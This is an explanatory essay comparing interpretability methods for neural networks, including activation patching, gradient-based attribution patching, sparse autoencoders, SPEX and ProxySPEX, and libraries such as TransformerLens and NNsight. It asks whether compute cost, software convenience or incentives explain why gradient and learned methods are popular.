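# How scale, software and incentives shape the choice of interpretability methods

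## The methods being compared and the possible reasons for their popularity

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network takes in numbers that represent words or pixels, transforms them through a series of arithmetic steps called layers, and outputs other numbers, such as a score for every word that could come next. The intermediate numbers are called activations. A network's components are the parts that a researcher can study separately: single neurons, whole layers, or, in the transformers behind today's language models, attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

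Training adds a second kind of run, the backward pass. Nearly all modern networks are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The backward pass finds that direction by working back from the error through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. Along the way, it computes the rate at which the error would change with a tiny change in each activation, which is called the activation's gradient. Anyone who can train a network can therefore also get the gradients of an output score with respect to the activations, by running the backward pass once from that score instead of from the error. Training doesn't compute what would happen if a component were missing, so finding that out requires removing the component and running the network again.

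### Three families of method

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a prompt that has become a standard test case: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". A competent language model continues with "Mary". Let M be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". M is clearly positive, and the task is to find the components that make it positive.

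Direct perturbation means changing an input or an activation, rerunning the network and measuring the change in M. Occlusion changes the input by hiding a word or a patch of an image. Ablation overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over many texts. This is crude because it destroys everything the activation carries, which may include the information that the text is English or that a name comes next. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on a second sentence, in which Mary gives the milk and "John" is the right ending, and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence, but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If M falls sharply, that component carries information about who gives and who receives, because the two sentences differ only in that. Using a second sentence that replaces "Mary"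 with "Alice" would instead locate the components that hold the names themselves.

Gradient attribution replaces the rerun with an estimate. Write h for a component's activation on the original sentence and h′ for its activation on the second one. Activation patching measures the left side of this expression, and attribution patching computes the right side:

$$M(h) - M(h') \;\approx\; \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\cdot (h - h')$$

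Suppose h is 2, h′ is 0 and the gradient is 0.5. The estimate is then 1, which is exact if M changes linearly between the two values. If M rises steeply and then levels off before the activation reaches 2, the gradient at that point is close to zero and the estimate misses a large effect. Integrated gradients, a related method, reduces this problem by averaging gradients at several points between h′ and h. Grad-CAM, the best-known member of the family for images, uses gradients to weight a late layer's activations and draws the result as a heatmap over the picture.

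The third family trains a new model to do the describing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual training objective:

$$\|h - b - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

Here D is the dictionary, z gives the amount of each entry to use, b is a constant, and Ω penalizes using many entries at once. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity, but neither rewards finding what the model itself uses. In the example, a researcher would hope for an entry that activates when a name appears for the second time. An activation verbalizer doesn't use a dictionary. It is a language model trained to take another model's activation and describe it in words,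 or to answer a question such as "who is about to receive the milk?"

Researchers can combine methods from different families. For example, they can patch an SAE entry as they would an attention head, or compute gradients for it. This makes it harder to count who uses which method.

### Faithfulness

An explanation can be clear and plausible without being faithful. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behavior for a particular input. They prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

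Two of the three are easy to try on the example. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops after deleting the words that the explanation singles out, and a large drop is better. Sufficiency measures the drop after keeping only those words, and it should be close to zero. An explanation that points to the word "Mary" alone would probably do well on comprehensiveness, since the model is unlikely to predict a name that is missing from its input. It would probably do badly on sufficiency, since nothing in "Mary" by itself indicates that the next word should be "Mary" again.

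The meaning of "faithful" shifts again for explanations in terms of internal components. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call an attribution faithful when its importance scores agree with the measured effects of interventions. A circuit is a subset of components and connections proposed as the part that performs a task, and researchers often call it faithful when it is both necessary and sufficient for the behavior. A claim that one method is "more faithful" than another therefore means little without the name of the measure.

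The deeper problem is that nobody has a correct answer to compare with, because gradient descent found the network's procedure and no one wrote it down. Researchers usually use intervention effects instead, but these can mislead in two ways. They can be too small. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when a researcher ablates the head that normally supplies the name, and in one study such compensation offset about 70% of the loss. The effects can also come from the wrong place. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a 2024 result by Makelov and others in which patching changed the model's answer through a route that was dormant until the patch activated it.

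Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is a general gap. A good score on an ablation or faithfulness test shows what changed under the intervention, but concluding that the proposed mechanism is the one the model uses requires further assumptions. Of ten papers they audited, five treated such a score as causal support without stating those assumptions, and three more did so in part. They chose the ten by hand and say that the sample cannot be used to estimate how common the practice is. A second audit of 30 papers found no section devoted to the assumptions in any of them, but the coders worked from titles and abstracts, where such a section could hardly appear. The argument does not depend on these counts. Researchers can avoid this gap only where they know the mechanism in advance, for instance because they built it into the network.

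### How common each family is

Any explanation of why gradients and trained tools are so popular assumes that they are, but there is no complete count of how often each interpretability method is used, and the partial counts disagree.

Part of the reason is that the field is hard to search. In April 2025, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability", the usual name for the study of networks' internal workings, and found 24 papers, as they report in *Unboxing the Black Box*. Many relevant papers never use the phrase, and much of the work appears on blogs and forums that the databases do not index. Broader searches also bring in mechanistic models from medicine and biology. Lamsiyah and colleagues, writing in October 2026, collected 138 studies on SAEs in language processing alone, but that count does not show what share of interpretability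 research uses SAEs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a catalogue in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, which tags over 200 papers by the method each used to locate components, including gradients. However, they were collecting work that helps improve models, so their list does not represent the whole field either.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest thing to a count of methods used on language models. It sorts 186 claims from 50 papers by the type of evidence behind them. Perturbation methods such as patching, ablation and steering (adding a direction to the activations to shift the output) supported 150 claims, while observational methods, including probes and lists of active SAE features, supported 36. The sample was not formally stratified, and 16 of the 50 papers were about circuit discovery, which relies heavily on patching. A language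 model did the sorting under human oversight, and seven models that repeated it agreed reasonably well on the type of evidence. Even with generous allowance for these limitations, a share of about four in five is evidence against the view that perturbation methods have lost out to other methods.

The choice of methods is quite different in medical imaging. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 studies, of which 36 used Grad-CAM and two used occlusion. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* covers 32 studies, of which 21 used Grad-CAM or a related map (a few of the related maps don't use gradients).

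But this has more to do with images than with medicine. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Shiddik, 2026) reviewed 70 studies across healthcare and found SHAP in 54%, LIME in 30% and Grad-CAM in 23%. In their general forms, SHAP and LIME rerun the model on many altered inputs and summarize the results as a weight for each input feature, so they are direct perturbation methods, although SHAP also has faster variants for particular kinds of model. About a quarter of the studies used models built from decision trees, which have no useful gradients. The percentages are rough, since the review's table of representative studies includes surveys and commentary alongside experiments, but they are enough to show that gradient methods do not dominate across healthcare.

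### Searching and verifying

Separating two uses of patching resolves much of the disagreement between these counts. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which patches components one at a time to find which ones might matter, from confirmatory patching, which tests a finished hypothesis. To confirm a circuit in the John and Mary example, a researcher would overwrite everything outside the circuit with activations from other sentences and check that the model still answers "Mary".

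Researchers now use gradients to search for candidate components and connections. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend attribution patching to speed up this search in large models. Barez and colleagues note that a version of it for connections between components scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas an older automatic method needed a separate run for each connection it tested. Researchers still mostly use perturbation to test the candidates, at least in research on language models. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat gradient scores for connections as a way to select candidates that interventions must then test, and Barez and colleagues say much the same of descriptive methods in general.

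This division of labor probably inflates perturbation's share in Joshi and colleagues' count. They coded each claim by the method that directly supported it, so a paper that searched with gradients and confirmed with ablation would count as interventional.

When researchers use a gradient score to choose which components to ablate, some errors matter more than others. If the score wrongly flags a component, the later ablation catches the mistake, but if it misses one, nobody tests that component and the error stays in the result. False alarms are therefore much less harmful than omissions in a search method, and a single accuracy figure that combines them is a poor measure of how well the method searches.

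Studies outside language models often skip the second step. In the dental review, 27 of the 61 studies evaluated their explanations only qualitatively. Al-Hammad and colleagues warn that an anatomically sensible heatmap can look credible without showing that the highlighted region influenced the output. Studies that skip the second step rely on the gradient method for both steps, so they need a stronger case for using it.

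### Five explanations

Gradients and learned tools do not dominate everywhere, so the question is why researchers so often use them for the search, and in some fields for the whole task. There are five possible explanations. They can all be partly true, but each implies something that the others do not.

1. Cost. Perturbation needs a new run for each thing it tests, and a large network has a great many things to test. If this is the main reason, the choice should follow the number of candidates: the same researcher, with the same software, should patch 30 layers directly and turn to gradients for a million neurons. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the expense of interventions also "paved the way" for SAEs, though they offer this as a remark and do not test it.
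2. Software. An idea can win because it fits the available tools, a kind of luck known as the software lottery. Use of a method should then jump when a popular library adds it, with no change in its cost or accuracy. Of two equally cheap methods, the one that takes fewer lines of code should spread further.
3. Incentives. Journals, benchmarks and employers may reward the kind of result that some methods readily produce, such as an attractive heatmap or a rising score. In that case a method should stay popular in print after tests have shown it to be weak, and people who need a correct answer for their own purposes should use it less than people who need a publication.
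4. The bitter lesson. This is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's claim that general methods which exploit growing compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. If it holds here, the lead of SAEs and verbalizers over hand-designed techniques should widen as their training budgets grow. It has little to say about Grad-CAM, whose formula does not improve with a bigger budget.
5. Accuracy. The popular methods may simply be better. They should then still win when cost is no object, on networks whose mechanism is known. For attribution patching this can hold only in a limited sense. It estimates what activation patching would show, so wherever patching effects are the standard, the best it can do is tie.

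The first two reasons, low compute and ease of coding, are hard to separate. Training requires gradients, so engineers made the backward pass both fast and easy to call, and researchers who use it get both benefits. Methods that need little compute but are awkward to code, or are easy to code but slow, are more useful for telling the two reasons apart.

If researchers use perturbation less because of its cost, cheaper computing should bring them back to it, as long as the network they study stays the same size. If the bitter lesson is right, cheaper computing should instead move them further toward trained tools.

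## Why cost favors gradients over exhaustive perturbation

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component on each pair of sentences. Testing 1,000 components on 100 pairs takes 100,000 forward passes, plus a few to save activations. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, however many components there are. This difference is the basis for the argument that compute alone explains the popularity of gradients, and that argument is strong when the network is large.

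### How one backward pass covers every component

The shortcut is a first-order Taylor expansion. Let f(a) be the score M when the researcher fixes one component's activation at a and lets the rest of the network run on the original sentence as usual. Then f(h) is the ordinary score, f(h′) is the score after patching, and the effect of the patch is

$$f(h') - f(h) = (h' - h)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial h} + \text{terms of second order and higher}$$

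Attribution patching keeps only the first term, which is the patched activation minus the clean activation, times the gradient.

Every component's expansion starts from the same unpatched run, so the same three passes serve all components. One forward pass on the original sentence gives h for every component, one on the second sentence gives h′, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. After that, each activation needs only a subtraction and a multiplication.

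The backward pass takes little compute because it applies the chain rule from the output back to earlier activations, reusing slopes along the way. Suppose M depends on a late activation y with slope 0.5, and y depends on 1,000 earlier activations, each with its own slope. The computer finds the 0.5 once and multiplies it by each of the 1,000 slopes. Working forward, a researcher would have to nudge each of the 1,000 activations separately and follow the change through y to M. In a real network, the backward method, called reverse-mode automatic differentiation, carries a list of slopes from each layer to the one before, and each step takes about as much arithmetic as running that layer forward. One pass is enough only because M is a single number, and separate gradients for 1,000 different outputs would require 1,000 backward passes.

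In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, because it also computes gradients for the weights. By that measure, attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes. It also needs more memory, because the computer has to store the forward pass's activations until the backward pass has used them.

### From 144 heads to 2.7 billion neurons

GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Patching all 144 heads takes 144 runs, which is about 36 times as much computation as attribution patching needs. But the John and Mary prompt has only 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the 144 runs take only about half a trillion arithmetic operations. A modern GPU can do that in a fraction of a second, so there is no need for an approximation here.

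*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion "neuron nodes" on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. A node is one neuron at one position in the text, so the total is the model's neurons, about 2.6 million, multiplied by 1,024. Exhaustive patching needs a forward pass for each node.

DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass, so training Chinchilla took about as much compute as running it forward on 4.2 trillion tokens. Exhaustive patching for one pair of prompts would require 2.7 billion forward passes of 1,024 tokens each, or about 2.8 trillion tokens, which is two-thirds of the training compute. A careful programmer could avoid about three-quarters of this work by not recomputing the layers and positions that a patch cannot affect,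 but the remainder would still take about a sixth of the training compute.

Saving compute was also the original motive for attribution patching. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which describes a project begun at Anthropic, explains that exact patching is fine for small models or coarse components but soon becomes impractical for specific neurons, connections between pairs of heads, or large models. In the post's example, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

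| Model and components | Runs for exact patching | Approximate saving from attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, whole heads | 144 | 36 times |
| GPT-2 XL, heads at each of 100 positions | 120,000 | 30,000 times |
| GPT-2 small, neurons at each of 15 positions | 550,000 | 140,000 times |
| Chinchilla 70B, neurons at each of 1,024 positions | 2.7 billion | 700 million times |

Nanda calls the comparison somewhat unfair, because nobody sensible would patch in this way. A researcher could first patch each head at all positions together, then patch only the important heads at each position separately. For GPT-2 XL, the first step would take 1,200 runs, and the second would take another 2,000 if 20 heads looked important. The saving from gradients would then fall from 30,000 times to 800, which is still large, but much of the headline figure comes from using the most wasteful alternative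 as the baseline.

### Searching with gradients and verifying with patching

Nanda proposed using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and real patching to check the highest-scoring components. Kramár and colleagues formalized this by computing the gradient estimate for every node, sorting the nodes by the size of the estimate, and patching them one at a time from the top. They measure compute as the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the K nodes with the largest true effects, including the passes spent on the estimates. If the correct order were known in advance, this would take K passes, since each node still has to be patched once.

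The tests used Pythia, a family of open language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One prompt names Barcelona and asks for its country, and the other does the same for Beijing. The largest Pythia model has about 740,000 neurons, so even a seven-token prompt like this has around five million nodes, one for each neuron at each token. Patching nodes in random order would take millions of runs to be sure of finding the top 1,000, while patching them in a perfectly ranked order would take 1,000 runs.

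Methods that patch many nodes at once were a fairer comparison. One patches random subsets and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given node with the average effect of those that don't. Another patches large blocks, then divides the blocks with the largest effects into smaller ones. If only one node in five million had any effect, splitting each block in three would find it in about 42 runs. On real prompts, however, many nodes have some effect, and the effects within a block can cancel. Attribution patching outperformed all of these alternatives, and it did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text.

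Most of the remaining compute is spent reaching nodes that the gradient wrongly ranks low. AtP*, an improved version by Kramár and colleagues, finds more of these nodes, but one of its fixes needs an extra backward pass for every layer. On some prompts, that fix added compute and found little. The team also devised a safeguard that needs less compute. It patches random subsets of the unverified nodes and uses the results to put a statistical upper limit on the effect of any node the search has missed. When averaging over many prompt pairs, this takes much less compute than verifying 1,024 nodes on each pair.

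So the least compute-intensive reliable procedure they found uses both gradients and patching. The gradient step comes first because it takes less compute, and patching can follow because by then few enough candidates remain to make it practical.

### Where cost stops deciding

Many questions about a network concern layers or heads. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that patching large components on short prompts is common and poses no performance problem, so their method would not help there. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions, patched the attention output, the MLP output (from the part of a layer that holds the neurons) and the combined output of every layer, in models of four sizes, on 215 test cases. In a 36-layer model, that means 108 patched runs per case and about 23,000 in total, which is a lot of computing for a laptop but not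 for a research group.

Switching from patching to gradients as the number of candidates grows saves compute, and the advice of both Nanda and Kramár and colleagues fits this pattern. Concern for accuracy would lead to the same switch. Nanda found the gradient estimate good for the outputs of single heads and bad for the residual stream, the running total that all the layers add to. Kramár and colleagues likewise expect it to work better on small components, whose effects are closer to linear. A researcher who cared only about accuracy would therefore also avoid gradients for whole layers, and would lose less accuracy by using them for neurons.

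Patching every layer at every position in a long document means testing many large components. If saving compute were the only concern, gradients would be the better choice here. But Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary patching or, if that takes too many runs, patching in blocks or random subsets. They recommend gradients only where they expect the approximation to hold. This is one group's advice, and they had not tested it on large components, but it suggests that compute limits better explain why exhaustive patching declined than what replaced it.

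### Combinations, and how SPEX and ProxySPEX find them

Patching components one at a time also misses effects that depend on several of them together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete account would need a run for every subset, or 2ⁿ runs for n components. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³ runs, so exhaustive perturbation is infeasible even on a small model. Attribution patching doesn't solve this problem, because it scores each component separately and gives no information about combinations.

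Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, show how perturbation can find combinations without trying them all. Their example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give positive scores to "never" and to "fails", although the positive meaning comes from the pair. SPEX hides different sets of words, records the model's output each time, and fits this formula:

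$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle} F(k)$$

Here m is a list of zeros and ones that marks which words stay visible, and each k is a subset of the words. The expression ⟨m,k⟩ counts the visible words in that subset, so the term changes sign whenever one of them appears or disappears. The weight F(k) measures how much the subset matters as a combination. There are 2ⁿ weights, but Kang and colleagues rely on two regularities: almost all the weights are close to zero, and the large ones belong to small subsets, usually of fewer than five words. SPEX uses these regularities to find the large weights in three steps.

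1. It builds a family of 256 masks by combining eight random groups of words. Because the masks vary in so few ways, the outputs reveal only 256 sums of weights, each mixing a great many. Most of the weights are negligible, so many of the sums contain just one large weight.
2. It repeats the family with a chosen set of words switched from visible to hidden or the reverse. A weight changes sign if its subset contains an odd number of the switched words. Each repetition therefore answers a yes-or-no question about which words are in the subset. Kang and colleagues take the sets from an error-correcting code, of the kind used to send data over noisy lines, so that the answers still identify the subset when some of them are wrong.
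3. It subtracts the weights it has identified from the sums, which leaves other sums with a single large weight, and repeats the process. Three independent families of masks help to separate weights that fall into the same sum in one of them.

SPEX needs about 3 × 256 × 5 × log n runs for an input of n words. For 100 words, that is about 20,000 runs, compared with about 75 million possible five-word combinations. Because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of n, 1,000 words need only one and a half times as many runs as 100. SPEX handled inputs of about 1,000 features, while earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only around 20. On long inputs, its explanations were up to 20% more faithful than those from methods that score words separately. Faithfulness was measured by R², the share of the variation in the model's output under random masks that the explanation predicts.

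Twenty thousand runs is still a lot for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold with no loss of faithfulness by using a third regularity. When a combination of three words matters, the pairs within it usually matter too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one word from an important combination were also important.

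ProxySPEX hides words at random and records the outputs. It then trains a low-compute stand-in for the model, made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. A decision tree splits on one word and then on another, so it builds larger combinations from smaller ones, consistent with the regularity. ProxySPEX calculates the weights F(k) exactly from the trees and keeps the largest; about 200 were enough. The explanations were 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a sparse linear regression that scores each word separately. The method was about three times faster on a small text model and five times faster on a larger image-and-text model, a smaller improvement than the reduction in runs. It does poorly when large combinations matter but their parts do not.

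The same approach works on components. Butler and colleagues took three layers at a time of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 heads per layer, and switched off random sets of those 96 heads. They measured accuracy on history questions for 5,000 sets, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. The model kept more of its accuracy when they removed the heads that ProxySPEX rated least useful than when they used the linear regression to choose heads or took the best of 5,000 random choices.

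These results show that perturbation doesn't need one run per possibility, but they don't make it competitive with gradients for very fine components. Butler and colleagues set the number of runs at two to eight times n log₂ n, where n is the number of features, so the runs grow faster than the features do. When n is large, this is far fewer than 2ⁿ runs. But for Chinchilla's 2.7 billion nodes, it would mean at least 60 times as many runs as patching every node individually.

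### Whether cheaper computing removes the constraint

Exhaustive perturbation is now practical on a network the size of GPT-2 small. Patching every neuron on the John and Mary prompt takes 550,000 runs, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a single modern GPU can finish in minutes at most. Doing the same for 1,000 such prompt pairs would take hours. Researchers who still use gradients to rank neurons in a model this small must have another reason, such as convenience.

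As networks grow, the compute needed for exhaustive patching rises faster than the compute needed for attribution patching. In a standard transformer, the number of neurons grows with depth times width, and the compute for a forward pass grows roughly with depth times the square of width. Doubling both depth and width gives four times as many neurons and makes each pass take eight times as much compute. Exhaustive patching then takes 32 times as much compute, and attribution patching takes eight times as much. If a laboratory's computing budget had also grown eightfold, attribution patching would use the same share of it as before, but exhaustive patching would use four times the share. Longer prompts widen the gap further, because exhaustive patching tests each neuron separately at every position. The number of layers only doubles, so patching whole layers remains practical.

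An SAE's dictionary has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that this makes intervention-based methods impractical. That is plausible for connections between entries, since two layers with 10,000 entries each have 100 million possible connections. Dictionary size matters less for patching single entries, because most are inactive on any given input and patching one that is zero on both prompts changes nothing. Kramár and colleagues cite SAEs with only 10 to 20 active entries per position for a layer of 500 neurons, which leaves 25 to 50 times fewer entries to patch than there are neurons.

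Compute alone doesn't explain the preference for gradients, because some methods need even less. Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, saves the activations from ordinary forward passes and uses sparse linear regression to predict later components from earlier ones. It needs no backward pass and provably takes less compute than a leading gradient method when prompts are long enough relative to the number of locations studied. But it finds which components depend on which, and Yin and colleagues don't claim that it recovers the effect of intervening on each connection, so researchers who want that effect have a reason to use more compute.

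Compute also gives researchers little reason to choose between gradient estimates and learned masks, which Arora and colleagues use, because both avoid exhaustive patching. Arora and colleagues' method trains a score for each component by repeatedly patching many components partway and adjusting the scores by gradient descent. Every training step covers all the components at once, so the number of passes does not depend on how many there are. In their extended tests, they gave the competing methods the same budget of 5,000 steps. Researchers therefore have to choose on other grounds, such as the ease of use that Nanda cited in favor of attribution patching. Its estimate is linear, which makes it easy to code and reason about, and a layer's attention score is the sum of its heads' scores.

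## How software made some methods easier to use than others

Ease of use can shape a whole field as well as one researcher's choice. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time handled large matrix multiplications badly, which made networks with many layers impractical to train. That changed in the 2000s, when researchers began to use graphics processors, which carry out many simple calculations at once. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores for a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

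Software can also make some methods easier to use than others. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, two programming languages that suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write. Hooker argues that the long popularity of rule-based AI is hard to separate from its fit with these languages. Interest in symbolic AI could also have shaped the languages, since LISP was designed with symbolic work in mind. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded with different hardware, and the same is true of software.

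Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, found signs of a similar "software lottery" in interviews with 26 language processing researchers. One said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do." Several remembered writing their code from scratch for each project, and one estimated that about 90% of the time went to reimplementing other people's papers. Shared frameworks such as PyTorch later made it far easier to build and train networks.

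The advantage is self-reinforcing. When a library makes a method easy to use, more papers use the method and release code for that library. Other researchers can then run the method as a comparison with little work, and developers write add-ons for the library with the most users. Anyone who wants to use something else has to build it alone. Some interviewees strongly disliked Python but still used it for most of their research because other languages lacked good toolkits.

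These interviews show what researchers believe about their field, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did. Most of the 26 interviewees worked at Western institutions, all had published at least three papers, and the questions were about language processing in general. The interviewees also blamed peer review and benchmarks for narrowing research, so software was only part of their explanation.

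### Hooks, TransformerLens and NNsight

In interpretability, the basic tool is the hook. PyTorch lets a programmer attach a function to any layer and runs that function whenever the layer runs, giving it the layer's input and output. The function can save the output or replace it, and the rest of the network continues with the replacement. Hooks on the backward pass give the same access to gradients. In the John and Mary example, patching the output of layer 5 at the last word looks roughly like this:

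```
saved = output of layer 5 on the second sentence

function swap(layer, input, output):
    output[last word] = saved[last word]
    return output

hook = attach swap to layer 5
scores = model(original sentence)
remove hook
```

This code is short but takes some care to write. Layer names differ between model families, and if a programmer forgets the last line, the patch stays in place for every later run.

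Neel Nanda wrote the library TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic, because the public tools frustrated him. Its early documentation, *Transformer Lens*, gives the aim as keeping the gap between an idea for an experiment and its result as small as possible. The library rewrote each supported model in one standard form, with named access points throughout. Researchers could use one command to save every activation and another to run the model with hooks, and the same code worked on GPT-2 and Llama. But somebody had to fit each new kind of model into the standard form by hand, and any mistake made the copy differ from the original.

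NNsight leaves the original model as it is. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a system in which the researcher writes the intervention inside a block of code:

```
with trace(model, remote = yes):
    on the second sentence:
        saved = layer 5 output[last word]
    on the original sentence:
        layer 5 output[last word] = saved
        scores = save(model output)
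```

NNsight records these lines as an intervention graph instead of carrying them out one by one. The graph lists the operations and the activations that each one reads or changes. When the block ends, NNsight merges the graph with the network's computation and runs the two together. The only restriction is that an intervention cannot depend on a value that the network computes later as a result of it.

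Because the graph is separate from the model, they can be on different computers. Turning on the "remote" option sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation that keeps large models loaded and lets many users share each copy. NDIF is free for research and runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, patching was faster remotely than locally for models of about three billion parameters or more.

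They also timed patching on a batch of 32 prompts like the John and Mary one. With Llama 3.1 8B, NNsight, TransformerLens and two other libraries all took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds. These times were so close that a researcher choosing between the libraries for this job was choosing on convenience or on which models each one supported.

The two designs have since moved closer together. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin layer on top of NNsight that gives the parts of more than 50 model variants the same names. TransformerLens no longer rewrites models. Larson, the library's new maintainer, admits in the April announcement *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that support for new models had lagged behind the field. The new version wraps the original model and needs only a short adapter for each architecture. It launched with 48 architectures, up from about two dozen model families at the release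 of version 2.0, and covers some 9,000 models. The commands for saving activations and running hooks are unchanged, so most old code needs only a new loading line.

### Ready-made dictionaries and circuit-tracer

Hooks give researchers access to activations but don't show what the activations mean. An SAE gives a list of possible meanings, and researchers can often download one instead of training it. For example, Google DeepMind has published SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

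Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) observe in *circuit-tracer* that many studies use such dictionaries, but few connect the entries into circuits. They attribute this to technical difficulty, since several libraries could train dictionaries but only one could find, draw and test circuits made from them. They didn't test this explanation, which they gave while releasing their own software. Finding circuits also takes more compute and human labor than looking up entries.

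Their library, circuit-tracer, uses transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input. Like an SAE, it expresses the result as a combination of a few dictionary entries, usually called features. The library builds a circuit in four steps.

1. It runs the prompt and records which features are active. It also records an error term for whatever the transcoders fail to predict.
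2. It freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors at the values they took on this prompt. The input to each feature is then a linear function of the earlier features.
3. It runs a backward pass from each output word and each feature of interest. Because everything in between is now linear, the gradient gives the exact direct effect of every earlier feature, where attribution patching would give an approximation.
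4. It removes the weak features and connections and draws the rest as a graph, which the researcher can label and then test by changing features.

The effects are exact only for the frozen network. The graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, and large error terms can hide important steps.

Hanna and colleagues tried the library on Gemma 2 2B with a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer. They reversed the Texas features and strongly activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

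Loading the model and producing such a graph takes about five lines of code. Users can also produce one on the website Neuronpedia without writing code, though only two models were available there at the time of the paper. The same tool finds candidates with gradients and tests them with interventions, so its popularity would not show that researchers were using perturbation less.

### Whether ease of coding favors gradients

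With hook libraries, gradient methods and patching take similar effort to code, so ease of coding probably does little to explain the preference for gradients. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show both in NNsight, and the code for either fits on a page. Activation patching takes two lines inside the tracing block. Attribution patching takes a short function that loops over the components, saves each activation and gradient, and calls the backward pass once. To search many components by activation patching, a researcher puts the loop around the whole run instead.

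Grad-CAM and integrated gradients appeared in 2016 and 2017, and TransformerLens in 2022, so the dates also don't fit the idea that hook libraries favoured gradient methods. These libraries may well have helped perturbation methods more, because patching an internal activation was harder than computing gradients before they existed.

Captum is a better test because it includes both gradient and perturbation methods. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025), a paper on a competing library, identifies Captum as the most widely used interpretability library for PyTorch by downloads and GitHub stars, and counts more than 35 ready-made methods in it. Users can switch between the two kinds of method by changing a few words of code, although occlusion also requires them to choose a patch size.

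Even without a library, occlusion is about the simplest method to code, and it doesn't need access to the network's internals. Grad-CAM needs the activations and gradients of a late layer, yet it was 18 times as common as occlusion in Al-Hammad and colleagues' dental review. Coding effort can't explain a gap that large, but familiarity might, since a researcher who has seen Grad-CAM in a dozen similar papers can copy a script from one of them.

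Automatic differentiation, the part of a framework that computes gradients, makes a stronger case for a software lottery. Perturbation only requires running the model and changing a number. Gradients require the derivative of every operation in the network, and before automatic differentiation, programmers had to derive and code each one by hand. Now the framework supplies them for any network that a researcher can train. If engineers had not needed gradients for training, a few interpretability researchers would probably not have built these tools themselves, and attribution patching might be a specialist technique. In that sense, gradient methods benefited from a software lottery. But the same engineering also made the backward pass fast, so the effect of convenience can't be separated from the effect of low compute.

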